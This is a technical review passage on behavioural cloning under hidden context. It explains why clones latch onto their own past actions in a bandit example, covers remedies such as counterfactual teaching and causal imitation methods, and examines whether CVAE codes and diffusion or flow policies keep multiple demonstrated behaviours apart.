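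In general, let $u$ be a hidden context that stays fixed for the episode, and let $P(s' \mid s, a, u)$ describe how the environment responds to an action. For simplicity, suppose that the starting state reveals nothing about $u$. If the expert produced the history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{cond}}(u \mid h_t) \propto p(u) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, u)\, P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, u).$$

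This is the conditional posterior, which counts the past actions as evidence. If the learner produced the history, each action instead has probability $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$. That factor is the same for every $u$, because the learner sees only the history, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

$$p_{\text{int}}(u \mid h_t) \propto p(u) \prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, u).$$

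The interventional posterior over the context treats the learner's own past actions as interventions. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. The learner's past actions still matter because they are needed to interpret the responses they produced, so deleting them from the clone's memory is not a general fix.

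Each posterior gives a policy that averages the expert's action probabilities over the contexts, weighted by the posterior probability of each context. A clone with memory, trained on recordings, learns the policy given by the conditional posterior, because that policy best predicts the expert's next action. More demonstrations or a larger network only bring the clone closer to that policy.

### Five arms and one failure

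Ortega and colleagues also devised a test problem that both Vuorio and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues reused. It is a bandit, a machine with five arms that each pay out at random. The best arm, which is equally likely to be any of the five, pays out with probability 3/4, and each of the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner sees only the pulls and their results.

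Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 and it fails. For the conditional posterior, we multiply the prior, the probability that the expert would pull arm 1, and the probability of a failure:

- If arm 1 is best, the product is $\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{6}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{100}$.
- If some other given arm is best, it is $\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{200}$.

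There are four other arms, so

$$p_{\text{cond}}(\text{arm 1}) = \frac{3/100}{3/100 + 4 \times 3/200} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The interventional posterior leaves out the probability of the pull:

$$p_{\text{int}}(\text{arm 1}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{4}} = \frac{1}{13}.$$

The prior was 1/5, so the conditional posterior has risen after a failure. A clone that uses it pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.27, up from 0.20. With the interventional posterior, the probability falls to 0.14.

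| What has happened so far | Arm 1 is best, conditional | Arm 1 is best, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One pull of arm 1, result unknown | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| One pull, success | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| One pull, failure | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Five pulls, five failures | 0.89 | 0.001 |

In the conditional posterior, a pull multiplies the odds of that arm against any other arm by six, and a failure divides them by only three, so each failed pull doubles the odds. This update is wrong only when the learner chose the pulls. It is correct when the learner is watching an expert, because an expert who keeps pulling a failing arm probably has a reason.

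Ortega and colleagues showed three sample runs of 20 pulls for each posterior, with arm 1 always the best. With the conditional posterior, one run found arm 1, another settled on arm 2, and the third settled on arm 3. With the interventional posterior, the learner tried more arms at first, and in every run at least eight of its last ten pulls went to arm 1.

### Why a small change decides between success and latching

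Swamy and colleagues tested when latching happens in this bandit by varying how often the expert pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback is wrong. They ran each combination for 2,000 steps and averaged over 100 trials. They computed both posteriors exactly, so the results don't depend on how well a network trained.

With the interventional posterior, the learner matched the expert for every combination except those where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. With the conditional posterior, the learner's performance changed sharply at certain boundaries. On one side of a boundary it also matched the expert, but on the other it could pick an arm at random and repeat it to the end, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes.

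A short calculation shows where such a boundary comes from. Suppose the conditional posterior has settled on a wrong arm, so the learner acts as an expert would if that arm were best. Let $p$ be the probability that an expert pulls the best arm, $q$ the probability that it pulls any given other arm, and $f$ the probability that the feedback is wrong. At each step, the logarithm of the odds of the wrong arm against the right one changes on average by

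$$(p-q)\ln\frac{p}{q} \;-\; (p+q)(1-2f)\ln\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

The first term comes from the learner's own actions and the second from the environment's responses. If the total is positive, the error reinforces itself, and if it is negative, the learner eventually abandons the wrong arm. In the example, $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.1$ and $f = 0.25$, and the total is $0.90 - 0.38 \approx 0.51$, so the learner can stay on a wrong arm indefinitely. The interventional posterior omits the first term, so it moves towards the truth whenever the feedback carries information.

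With this expert, the sign changes when the feedback is wrong about 14% of the time. With the original feedback, it changes when the expert pulls the best arm about 43% of the time. A slightly noisier expert can therefore be better to learn from. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues, who found that cloning succeeded over a wider range of feedback noise as the expert made more mistakes. Their learners also made some extra random pulls, so their boundaries may not match these values exactly.

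### When plain memory is enough

A clone with a memory works well when most of the evidence about the context comes from the environment's responses, because the two posteriors are then nearly equal. In the bandit problem, Vuorio and colleagues varied the expert from perfect to random, and the results from fully reliable to random. The interventional policy stayed close to the expert throughout, but the conditional policy matched the expert only when the expert's behaviour was more random than the environment's responses.

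Each press of the brake gives more evidence about the van's load, so one or two misleading actions hardly matter. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about observations rich enough to effectively identify the task, and they expect the same in language models when the text contains enough information about what its writer knows or wants.

The danger is greatest with a consistent expert in an unpredictable environment. Vuorio and colleagues add that it is also high when the context always affects the expert but affects the environment only in some places. For example, drivers slow down for ice on a distant stretch of road long before their tyres slip. Until the learner reaches the ice, its own speed is the only apparent evidence of it.

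A clone can have low error on recorded episodes and still perform poorly when it acts on its own. In Vuorio and colleagues' bandit test, a recurrent clone closely matched the exact conditional policy on the expert's episodes, where that policy is right. It kept matching that policy in its own runs, but there it performed much worse than the expert.

### An intent can be chosen, but a fact has to be discovered

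In the original corridor, a clone should repeat its first choice, because remembering its own turns lets it reproduce the experts' consistent runs. If it used the interventional posterior, the probability of each type would stay at one half, and it would return to the averaged policy.

If the environment's responses don't depend on the hidden context, the clone's probability for each action, multiplied by the probability of the response, equals the probability of that step in the demonstrations. Multiplying the steps together gives the same distribution of whole episodes. No error can build up, because no context was fixed before the learner began to act. If the responses do depend on the context, the true context was fixed before the learner's first action, and it keeps affecting the responses whichever actions the learner chooses.

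A learner may therefore choose an intent freely and then keep it, as a latent-state model does when it draws a type at the entrance. For a fact about the environment, such as which arm is best, the learner has to start from the prior and update only on the environment's responses. Memory doesn't help if the fact leaves no trace in anything the learner observes, as with the horn in the driving example when nothing in the images reflects it.

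Another person's intent can also be something the learner has to discover. In the errands version of the corridor, a learner that works for one person can't find out where that person's errands are by watching its own turns. It would need some reaction from the person.

Many recordings contain both kinds of context. For example, drivers differ in style and also know things about the road. A learner that copies them should pick one style and keep it, but infer the state of the road from how the car responds. A single latent state fitted to such recordings may mix the two, with no label to tell them apart. It is useful to check whether the fitted model predicts that the car will respond differently to the same action in different latent states. If it does, the latent state contains at least some fact that the learner must discover.

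### Training on the learner's own histories

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, in which the learner acts during training while the expert looks on. At each step the learner predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows the context, then reveals what it would have done, and the log loss penalises the learner for assigning that action a low probability.

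In the bandit, arm 1 is best in only one in thirteen of the training episodes in which the learner first pulled arm 1 and failed, so the expert answers "arm 1" in 14% of them. The learner comes to predict that frequency, and so learns the interventional policy without computing any posterior. In the expert's own recordings, by contrast, arm 1 is best in a third of the episodes that begin with a failed pull of arm 1.

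DAgger collects its labels in much the same way, though its purpose was to stop the learner drifting into unfamiliar states. Ortega and colleagues point out that when nothing is hidden, a clone that predicts the expert perfectly gains little from DAgger. When the context is hidden, labels on the learner's own histories are necessary however good the clone is.

Swamy and colleagues proved how such a learner does in the long run. They measure the average difference in reward per step between expert and learner, $\frac{1}{T}\big(J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)\big)$, where $J$ is the expected total reward over $T$ steps. As $T$ grows without limit, this difference is at most

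$$H\,\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$$

for interactive imitation. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in the learner's own episodes, and $H$ limits how much it costs the expert to recover from any single wrong action. The difference vanishes if the history eventually identifies the context, early mistakes can be undone at a limited cost, and some available policy uses the history well enough. A similar result, without $H$, holds for methods that match rewards by acting in the environment, such as GAIL.

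For cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of the errors at all steps, so mistakes made before the context was clear still count. Swamy and colleagues show that this bound can be tight, using the example of a learner that steps off a cliff with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Its error at each step shrinks to zero, but the sum of the errors grows without limit, and the learner eventually falls. This example has no hidden context and the learner can't climb back up, so it doesn't show that cloning fails where mistakes can be undone; the bandit is better evidence for that.

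The theorem concerns a long-run average, which ignores losses at the start, so it gives no guarantee in Poisoned Doors, where the first door decides the outcome. It also requires that the history come to identify the context while the learner behaves like the expert. If the expert never listens at the tiger's door, a learner that imitates the expert won't listen either, and so won't hear the tiger. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that even the interventional policy may not find the context as fast as possible.

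Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it received the target after 200 steps. Each clone trained on 25 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, with either the current state alone or a five-step history. The history lowered the clones' reward on average. It did not lower DAgger's reward, and it eventually improved DAgger's predictions of the expert's actions.

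These control results are weaker evidence than the bandit results. DAgger trained on about 180 additional expert-labelled runs on HalfCheetah and 225 on Ant, so it had far more data than the clones. When Vuorio and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah test with unlimited expert data, a clone with a memory did as well as DAgger. They suspect that the earlier clone drifted because it had too few demonstrations, which is a different problem from latching. Their result also fits the rule for plain memory, since an indicator that is never wrong is strong evidence about the target. The clone failed only when they made the indicator random 20% of the time.

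### Learning the responses first

Recordings alone can't supply the labels for counterfactual teaching. If the learner picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the learner's action can't fill the gap, because it may come from a different context. Ortega and colleagues stress that this problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, and that solving it requires a hypothesis about the hidden context.

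A latent-state model is such a hypothesis. Once it has a policy and a set of response probabilities for each latent state, it can leave out the policy factor when it reads the learner's own history. Vuorio and colleagues prove that this works in an idealised case. They estimate the expert's policy $\hat\pi_n$ and the response probabilities $\hat P_n$ separately for each recorded trajectory $n$, and then weight the trajectories by how well they explain the responses the learner has seen:

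$$\hat p(n \mid h_t) \propto \prod_{i<t} \hat P_n(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_n \hat p(n \mid h_t)\, \hat\pi_n(a \mid s_t).$$

With infinitely many trajectories of infinite length, this is exactly the interventional policy. The proof requires the context to stay fixed and every trajectory to include every action in every state infinitely often. The bandit's expert meets the second condition because it sometimes pulls each arm. The Lighthouse expert never walks to the empty end, so its recordings don't show what the learner would find there.

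Their practical method fills this gap by letting the learner explore. It needs no reward and no further help from the expert, and it has three parts:

1. The learner acts in the environment without knowing the context. An inference network reads each episode so far and outputs a distribution over a latent state, and a second network uses the latent state to predict the environment's next response.
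2. The trained inference network reads the expert's recordings and assigns a latent state to each. A policy then learns by behavioural cloning from the state and the latent state together.
3. At run time, the learner alternates between updating its latent state and acting on it.

The exploring learner doesn't know the context, so its actions provide no information about the context beyond what the responses already show. The inference network therefore learns the interventional posterior. For the same reason, the network can't infer a pure intent, which never affects the responses, so the policy would average over the possible intents.

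In the bandit, the method converged to the exact interventional policy, though it needed more training than the plain clone. Vuorio and colleagues then tested it on three control tasks with added randomness. In LunarLander, the controls for the left and right engines might be swapped, and 15% of actions were replaced by random ones. The other two tasks were the noisy HalfCheetah and an Ant that had to reach a hidden goal using only noisy readings of the goal's direction and distance.

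The method clearly beat the plain recurrent clone on all three tasks. It matched DAgger on two and came close on Ant, where a learner may set off in the wrong direction and then has no expert to correct it. GAIL beat the plain clone on LunarLander but did worse on the other two. In theory GAIL can overcome hidden contexts, but the long-run theorem assumes that training succeeds.

These tests used freshly generated expert data throughout, so they don't show how well the method works with a few dozen demonstrations. The method also leaves drift unsolved, because the policy still learns by cloning. Vuorio and colleagues describe a version that needs only recordings and generates practice episodes with a learned model of the environment, but they expect its learning problem to be harder.

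### Contexts that change, and noise in the recordings

If the context changes during the episode, the learner can still update on responses alone. For a context that depends only on its previous value, the recursion that Ortega and colleagues give becomes

$$b_{t+1}(u') \propto \sum_u P(u' \mid u)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, u)\, b_t(u),$$

where $b_t(u)$ is the probability of context $u$ before the response at step $t$. This is like the forward pass of a latent-state model without the factor for the action. It needs a model of both the responses and the changes, and recent work on causal imitation asks what a learner can recover from recordings without one.

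Shao and colleagues combine a changing context with confounding noise that neither the expert nor the learner observes. The recorded action is $a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \epsilon_t$, and the noise $\epsilon_t$ also affects the states. A clone with a memory then learns to predict both the expert's decision and the noise. To address this, they use an instrument, a variable related to the inputs but not to the noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* illustrates the idea with air ticket sales. Fuel prices affect sales only through the ticket price, so they help separate the effect of price from that of unrecorded demand.

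Here the instrument is the older part of the history. If noise more than $k$ steps apart is independent, the history up to step $t-k$ says nothing about the current noise. The policy $\pi_h$ that they want therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_{t-k}] = \mathbb{E}[\pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}].$$

Their algorithm first trains a model to generate the last $k$ steps from the older history, then fits the policy on those generated steps. On a simulated ticket-pricing task with 40 recorded trajectories, it came closest to the expert, while policies cloned with and without history scored little better than a random policy. At $k = 20$ it lost most of its advantage over a method that ignores the expert's context, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about the present.

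The method requires noise that is added to the action and a known limit on how long that noise lasts. It identifies the expert's average action given the history, but Shao and colleagues say that the hidden contexts themselves remain unidentifiable. The average is also taken over histories that the expert produced. So the method removes the noise, but it does not stop the learner from counting its own past actions as evidence, and the learner could still latch.

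Tagor and colleagues ask which observations the learner can safely use. In their main example, a robot ant crosses a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way the ant faces, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict the expert's turns during training, but its readings mislead the learner when the pattern of winds changes. Their method determines from a causal diagram that the learner should ignore the compass, and it uses a short window of the remaining observations and past actions.

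The table shows success rates in per cent after such a change. In HumanoidMaze, ground tremors correspond to the wind, and a vibration sensor corresponds to the compass.

| Task | Expert | Cloning, all sensors | Cloning, safe inputs | IQ-Learn, all sensors | IQ-Learn, safe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 87.6 | 0 | 77.9 | 0 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze, large | 55.9 | 0 | 39.8 | 0 | 58.9 |
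| HumanoidMaze, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 19.1 |

Only the learners with safe inputs received a history, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the misleading sensor. But the versions of IQ-Learn did about equally well under the training conditions, which suggests that the change of wind was the main cause. Testing only under the training conditions would have missed the problem. Windows of one to ten steps worked best, and windows of 100 steps did much worse. If the diagram is right, the method identifies a safe set of inputs, but it doesn't infer the wind.

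Noisy measurements of the context can be useful even when the learner shouldn't act on them. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who adjusts to the grip of the road, while the recordings contain only rough signs of it, such as wheel slip. Bo and Ghassami use the measurement and the previous state as two proxies for the hidden context, to estimate what the expert would do if someone placed it in state $s$, with the contexts weighted by how common they are overall.

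For a given state $s$, let the matrix $M$ hold the expert's action probabilities in each context, $N$ the probability of each measurement in each context, and $Q$ the probability of each context given each previous state. The recordings reveal only the products $MQ$ and $NQ$, and the overall measurement frequencies $Np$, where $p$ lists the overall frequencies of the contexts. If the matrices are square and invertible, then

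$$(MQ)(NQ)^{-1}(Np) = Mp,$$

which is the average they want, although $M$, $N$, $Q$ and $p$ all remain unknown. The proxies must have at least as many distinct values as the context and be informative enough for the inverse to exist. The expert's action must also depend on the previous state only through the current state and the hidden context.

The resulting policy takes the most likely action under $Mp$. Bo and Ghassami tested it in a simulation and on intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, where the hidden context was the patient's previous lactate level. The policy's errors stayed stable when they changed how the measurements related to the context, whereas a clone that used the measurements got much worse. Without such a change, they consider cloning from the measurements sensible, because that clone can respond to the context, while their own policy has only one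 action for each state. On a road that is usually dry, their policy would brake as if the road were dry even when the wheels were slipping on ice.

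## Do neural latent codes and diffusion policies keep the behaviours apart?

Most of the latent-state models described so far choose from a short list of behaviours, each with its own policy. Large robot-learning systems usually use one neural network for every behaviour, and an extra input, either a learned code or random noise, determines which one it produces. Training doesn't guarantee this effect, because the network can learn to produce much the same actions whatever the code or noise is.

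### Choosing many actions at once

These systems usually predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the policy outputs together. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses chunks in ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which controls a pair of cheap robot arms. ACT takes camera images and joint positions and predicts the next 100 target positions for each of 14 joints, about two seconds of movement.

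A sampled choice holds until the chunk ends. Suppose a learner in the corridor samples each chunk with the same frequency as the experts, but sees only its current position when it starts a new one. If each chunk covers one fork, all three turns agree in 25% of runs. If one chunk covers the first two forks and another covers the third, they agree in $0.82 \times 0.5 = 41\%$. If a single chunk covers the whole corridor, they agree in 73%, the same as for the experts.

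Zhao and colleagues note that chunking also helps when people pause during a demonstration. A policy that predicts one action from the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted, whereas a chunk can contain the whole pause. Chunking doesn't create a risk of latching, because the policy's input includes no past actions.

The drawback is that the robot can't react until the chunk ends. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. A regression policy trained on 30-step chunks achieved an overlap of 0.75 with the target when it replanned after every five actions, and 0.33 when it carried out all 30 before replanning.

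In ACT's simulated tasks, lengthening the chunk from one action to 100 raised average success from 1% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the policy making fewer decisions, which gives mistakes fewer chances to compound. So the improvement isn't evidence that ACT separates behaviours, since a regression policy can average whole chunks just as it averages single actions.

### A code for what the observation leaves out

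To deal with variation between demonstrations, ACT uses a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). It has three parts:

- The encoder, $q(z \mid a, s)$, receives the observation $s$ and the recorded chunk $a$, and outputs a bell curve from which training draws a code $z$, a short list of numbers.
- The decoder, $f(z, s)$, turns the observation and the code into a chunk.
- The prior, $p(z \mid s)$, supplies the code at run time, when there is no recorded chunk to encode.

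The training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - f(z,s) \rVert_1 + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a,s)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid s)\big).$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the chunk. In the example of drivers approaching a tree, the encoder could lower this error by giving left-steering chunks codes near $-1$ and right-steering chunks codes near $+1$, so that the decoder no longer has to average them. The second term, weighted by the constant $\beta$, pulls the codes towards the prior, so that the decoder receives similar codes in training and at run time.

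The trouble is that the second term also penalises information. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a,s)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid s)\big) = I(A;Z \mid S) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid s)\big).$$

Here $I(A;Z \mid S)$ is the information the code carries about the action beyond what the observation provides, and $q(z \mid s)$ is the distribution of codes over all the chunks recorded at $s$. The penalty can reach zero only if the code adds no information about the action.

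### How much information the code needs

Datres and colleagues worked out how much information is enough. If an observation allows $K$ equally likely behaviours, an observer's uncertainty about which one the expert chose is $\ln K$ nats. (A nat is a unit of information; a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.) If the decoder always reproduces the right behaviour, the code must have removed all of that uncertainty, and the encoder could have got the information only from the action. Therefore

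$$I(A;Z \mid S) \geq \ln K,$$

which is 1.39 nats for four behaviours and 2.77 for sixteen. If the decoder may be wrong 10% of the time, four behaviours need only 0.95 nats.

A strong penalty makes this impossible. Let $C$ be the loss of a model whose code carries no information, so that its penalty is zero. A trained model that does at least as well has a total loss of at most $C$, and its penalty term alone can't exceed that, so

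$$I(A;Z \mid S) \leq \frac{C}{\beta}.$$

To test this, Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks in a square with obstacles, each with 1,000 demonstrations. Circle has two routes. Sequential has two left-or-right decisions in a row, so it has four routes. Radial has sixteen goals around a common start, and Corridor has sixteen passages to the same goal. The policy receives one picture at the start and outputs the whole 60-step path as a single chunk.

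The table shows what happened on Sequential as they raised $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Information about the route (nats) | Wrong route decoded | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.39 | 0% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 1.27 | 4% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 22% | 73% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

The bound rules out 90% accuracy only when $\beta$ is above 0.365, but the code had already become useless at 0.04. Comparing the reduction in reconstruction error with the divergence penalty predicts the collapse better. At $\beta = 0.01$, the code lowered the reconstruction error by 0.040, from 0.347 to 0.307, and its divergence from the prior was 1.44 nats. The reduction exceeds the penalty, which is $\beta$ times the divergence, only if $\beta$ is below $0.040/1.44 \approx 0.028$. Datres and colleagues recommend using half that value.

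### When the prior misses the useful codes

A very low $\beta$ causes a different problem, because the encoder can place its codes wherever they help reconstruction, and at run time the prior may supply codes the decoder never learned to handle. On Circle, lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced success from 97% to 77%, even though the codes still identified the route perfectly.

An alternative penalty compares the distribution of codes across all chunks with the prior, instead of pulling each chunk's codes towards it. Left-steering and right-steering chunks can then occupy different parts of the distribution without increasing the penalty. Datres and colleagues tried two such penalties. With one, 72% of decoded paths were valid when the codes came from the encoder, but only 57% when they came from the prior. For the ordinary CVAE, the figures were 65% and 61%.

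The gap can be far larger when the right actions vary with the observation. On Push-T with camera images, a policy of this kind with a fixed prior had almost no overlap with the target. Overlap rose to 0.44 when a network predicted the prior from the image, and to 0.75 when training also matched codes to images. Reconstruction from the encoder's codes was about equally good in all three versions, so checking reconstruction alone would not have revealed the problem.

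### The latent code in ACT

ACT sets $\beta$ to 10 and always uses a code of zero at run time. Zhao and colleagues reported that removing the code from training lowered average success from 35.3% to 2% in two simulated tasks with human demonstrations, but made almost no difference with demonstrations from a scripted controller. This looked like good evidence that the code was capturing variation in the human demonstrations.

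Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the test with the original code and did not find the drop. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder than without it (95% confidence interval −7.0 to 13.6). Three pairs of longer runs gave a difference of 3.9 points (interval −3.7 to 11.5). The encoder may help or hurt slightly, but a loss of 33 points is well outside both intervals. Kang couldn't determine what caused the published result, partly because the 2023 paper doesn't give the training length for this test.

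The bound explains why the code has so little effect at the default setting. ACT's reconstruction error was about 0.09 in Kang's models, so with $\beta = 10$ the code can carry at most about 0.009 nats. Distinguishing two equally likely behaviours takes 0.69 nats. Kang also replaced the encoder's output with random noise during training on one of the tasks, and the success rate was 74.0%, compared with 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% without it.

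Lowering the penalty did not fix this. Even at $\beta = 0.001$, where the bound allows much more information, the code carried at most 0.002 nats. With no penalty, the code reduced the reconstruction error by 84%, but it still didn't represent a demonstrator's style. Kang could partly predict the speed of the encoded chunk from the code, but not the speed, timing or smoothness of the whole demonstration.

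Kang then added a hidden context. A coin toss decided whether a scripted robot would hand over a cube high or low, and the first observations didn't show which. At $\beta = 0.001$ and above, the code gave the decoder almost no help. At $\beta = 0.00001$, it cut the early reconstruction error by 76% to 83%, but the resulting policies succeeded less often than policies trained without an encoder. One likely reason is that the code is set to zero at run time, and once a decoder relies on the code, zero need not correspond to any demonstrated behaviour.

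### Rewarding behaviour that reveals the code

An older approach rewards the policy for using the code. In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) gave a GAIL policy a random code as an extra input. As in InfoGAIL, they rewarded the policy when another network could infer the code from its behaviour.

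Without this extra reward, the policy lost behaviours. A robot arm reached only one target when there were two, and only two when there were four. A two-legged walker learned only to jump, when it should also have learned to run forwards and backwards, and a humanoid only balanced. With the reward and a separate code value for each behaviour, the arm reached every target and the walker learned all three skills. The humanoid also learned three skills, though it ran backwards poorly. With a continuous code, the arm still reached only two of the four targets.

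Hausman and colleagues split the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs and shuffled them, which would make the two types in the corridor impossible to identify. Their method could still work because the behaviours mostly occupy different states. A robot running forwards has a different velocity from one running backwards, so a single state is enough to tell them apart.

The reward can also create differences that the experts didn't show. In one test, all the demonstrations reached a single target in the same way, but the policy learned a different path for each of two codes. So different behaviour under different codes is weak evidence that the experts differed. The method also requires training in the environment, so it doesn't directly fix a clone trained only on recordings.

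### From noise to actions

Diffusion and flow policies have no encoder. They start with random noise of the same size as an action chunk and turn it into a chunk over several steps. To train a flow policy, one mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with noise $u$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,u + t\,a, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1,$$

and trains a network to predict the direction $a - u$ from $x_t$, $t$ and the observation. At run time the policy starts from fresh noise at $t = 0$ and follows the predicted directions to $t = 1$, often in about ten steps.

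The loss is squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over the chunks that could have produced $x_t$. At $t = 0$ any chunk could have, so the predicted direction points towards the mean of them all. As $t$ grows, $x_t$ contains more of one chunk and less noise, until only one behaviour fits. A diffusion policy similarly removes noise in stages. In the versions that Datres and colleagues tested, the only randomness is the starting noise, so each policy is a fixed map from noise to actions.

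These maps are limited because they are continuous. Suppose that steering within 20 degrees of straight ahead hits the tree, and that a policy turns one random number from a standard bell curve into a steering angle. If the policy can steer both left and right, its angle must pass through that 40-degree range as the random number varies. If the angle changes by at most 40 degrees per unit of noise and both sides are equally likely, at least 38% of samples hit the tree. That minimum falls to 4% at 400 degrees per unit and 0.4% at 4,000.

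Datres and colleagues prove a general version. Let $L$ be the greatest rate at which the action changes with the noise, and $\Delta$ the smallest distance between two behaviours. If $N$ behaviours each have a probability above $\tau$, the probability $B$ of an invalid action satisfies

$$B \geq (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2L}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. With $\tau = 0.01$, keeping invalid actions to 1% requires $L/\Delta$ to be at least about $1.33(N-1)$. The table compares this with estimates for one flow policy on each navigation task.

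| Task | Routes | Ratio $L/\Delta$ needed | Ratio estimated | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 4.0 | 17.7 | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.7 | 41% |

The estimates come from a limited number of noise samples, so the true ratios may be higher, but the pattern fits the theory. The theory also implies that making a network smoother, which engineers often do to stabilise training, can make it lose behaviours. The same bound applies to a CVAE's decoder if one treats the code as the noise.

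### Sixteen routes are harder than four

An attempt at these tasks succeeds if the path avoids the obstacles, ends near a valid endpoint and isn't much shorter than the experts' paths. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs.

| Policy | Circle | Sequential | Corridor | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CVAE | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| CVAE, penalty on the whole cloud | 92% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
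| Discrete codes | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Flow | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |

Regression averaged the routes and never produced a valid path. On the two sixteen-route tasks, every generative policy completed 94% or more of the routes at least once in 200 runs, but only 34% to 52% of its runs succeeded. The policies with discrete codes did poorly on the easier tasks mainly because some of their training runs collapsed completely.

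Paths that fall between two routes probably account for only some of the failures. Averaged over the four tasks, only 65% of the CVAE's paths were valid even when its encoder received a correct path to reproduce. With sixteen routes, there are also fewer demonstrations per route and less room between obstacles. None of the policies tested received the route's number as an input, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty lies in drawing an accurate path.

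### A robot with two safe places to grasp

Datres and colleagues also tested a surgical robot on a model of the abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel on either side of a sensitive area without touching that area. The training data contained 45 demonstrations for each side, and each policy made 20 attempts.

The regression policy failed every time, because it aimed between the two sides and grasped the sensitive area. A flow policy succeeded 19 times and used both sides equally. One CVAE variant collapsed to a single side during training but still succeeded 17 times, as often as another variant that used both.

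Losing one behaviour is therefore much less harmful here than averaging the two. Which side to grasp is purely a matter of intent, so the robot needs only one. It would need the other if an instrument or a fold of tissue blocked the first.

### How often do benchmarks contain several behaviours?

The navigation and grasping tasks have several behaviours by design. To find out how common this is elsewhere, Datres and colleagues estimated the number of behaviours at about 1,000 states in each of several robot datasets. For each state, they collected similar states from other demonstrations and fitted a mixture of bell curves to those states and the actions that followed. They counted the peaks in the predicted action distribution at the original state, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On the navigation tasks, this method gave estimates of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 behaviours.

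| Dataset | Behaviours, next 10 actions | Behaviours, next 30 actions | Regression | Generative policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (overlap, maximum 1) | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.63–0.83 |
| Kitchen (goals out of 4) | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.76 | 1.78–3.21 |
| BlockPush (goals out of 2) | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.99 | 0.47–1.92 |
| LIBERO (success) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 94% | 92–97% |
| Meta-World (success) | 1.04 | 1.07 | 58% | 34–74% |
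| Tissue grasping (success) | 1.47 | 2.27 | 0% | 65–95% |

All the datasets except tissue grasping are simulated benchmarks, and the first three scores are for policies that receive the state instead of images. Researchers have often used Push-T, Kitchen and BlockPush to demonstrate policies that can represent several behaviours. But the estimates are close to one, and regression is competitive on most of the benchmarks.

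Hidden context may still cause harm when the average is near one, because forks may be rare. If the corridor had 30 cells, three of them forks with two choices each, the average would be 1.1, even though the expert's type matters at every fork. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at a few branching states. The scores are stronger evidence than the average, since a policy that averaged two incompatible actions at an important fork would usually fail.

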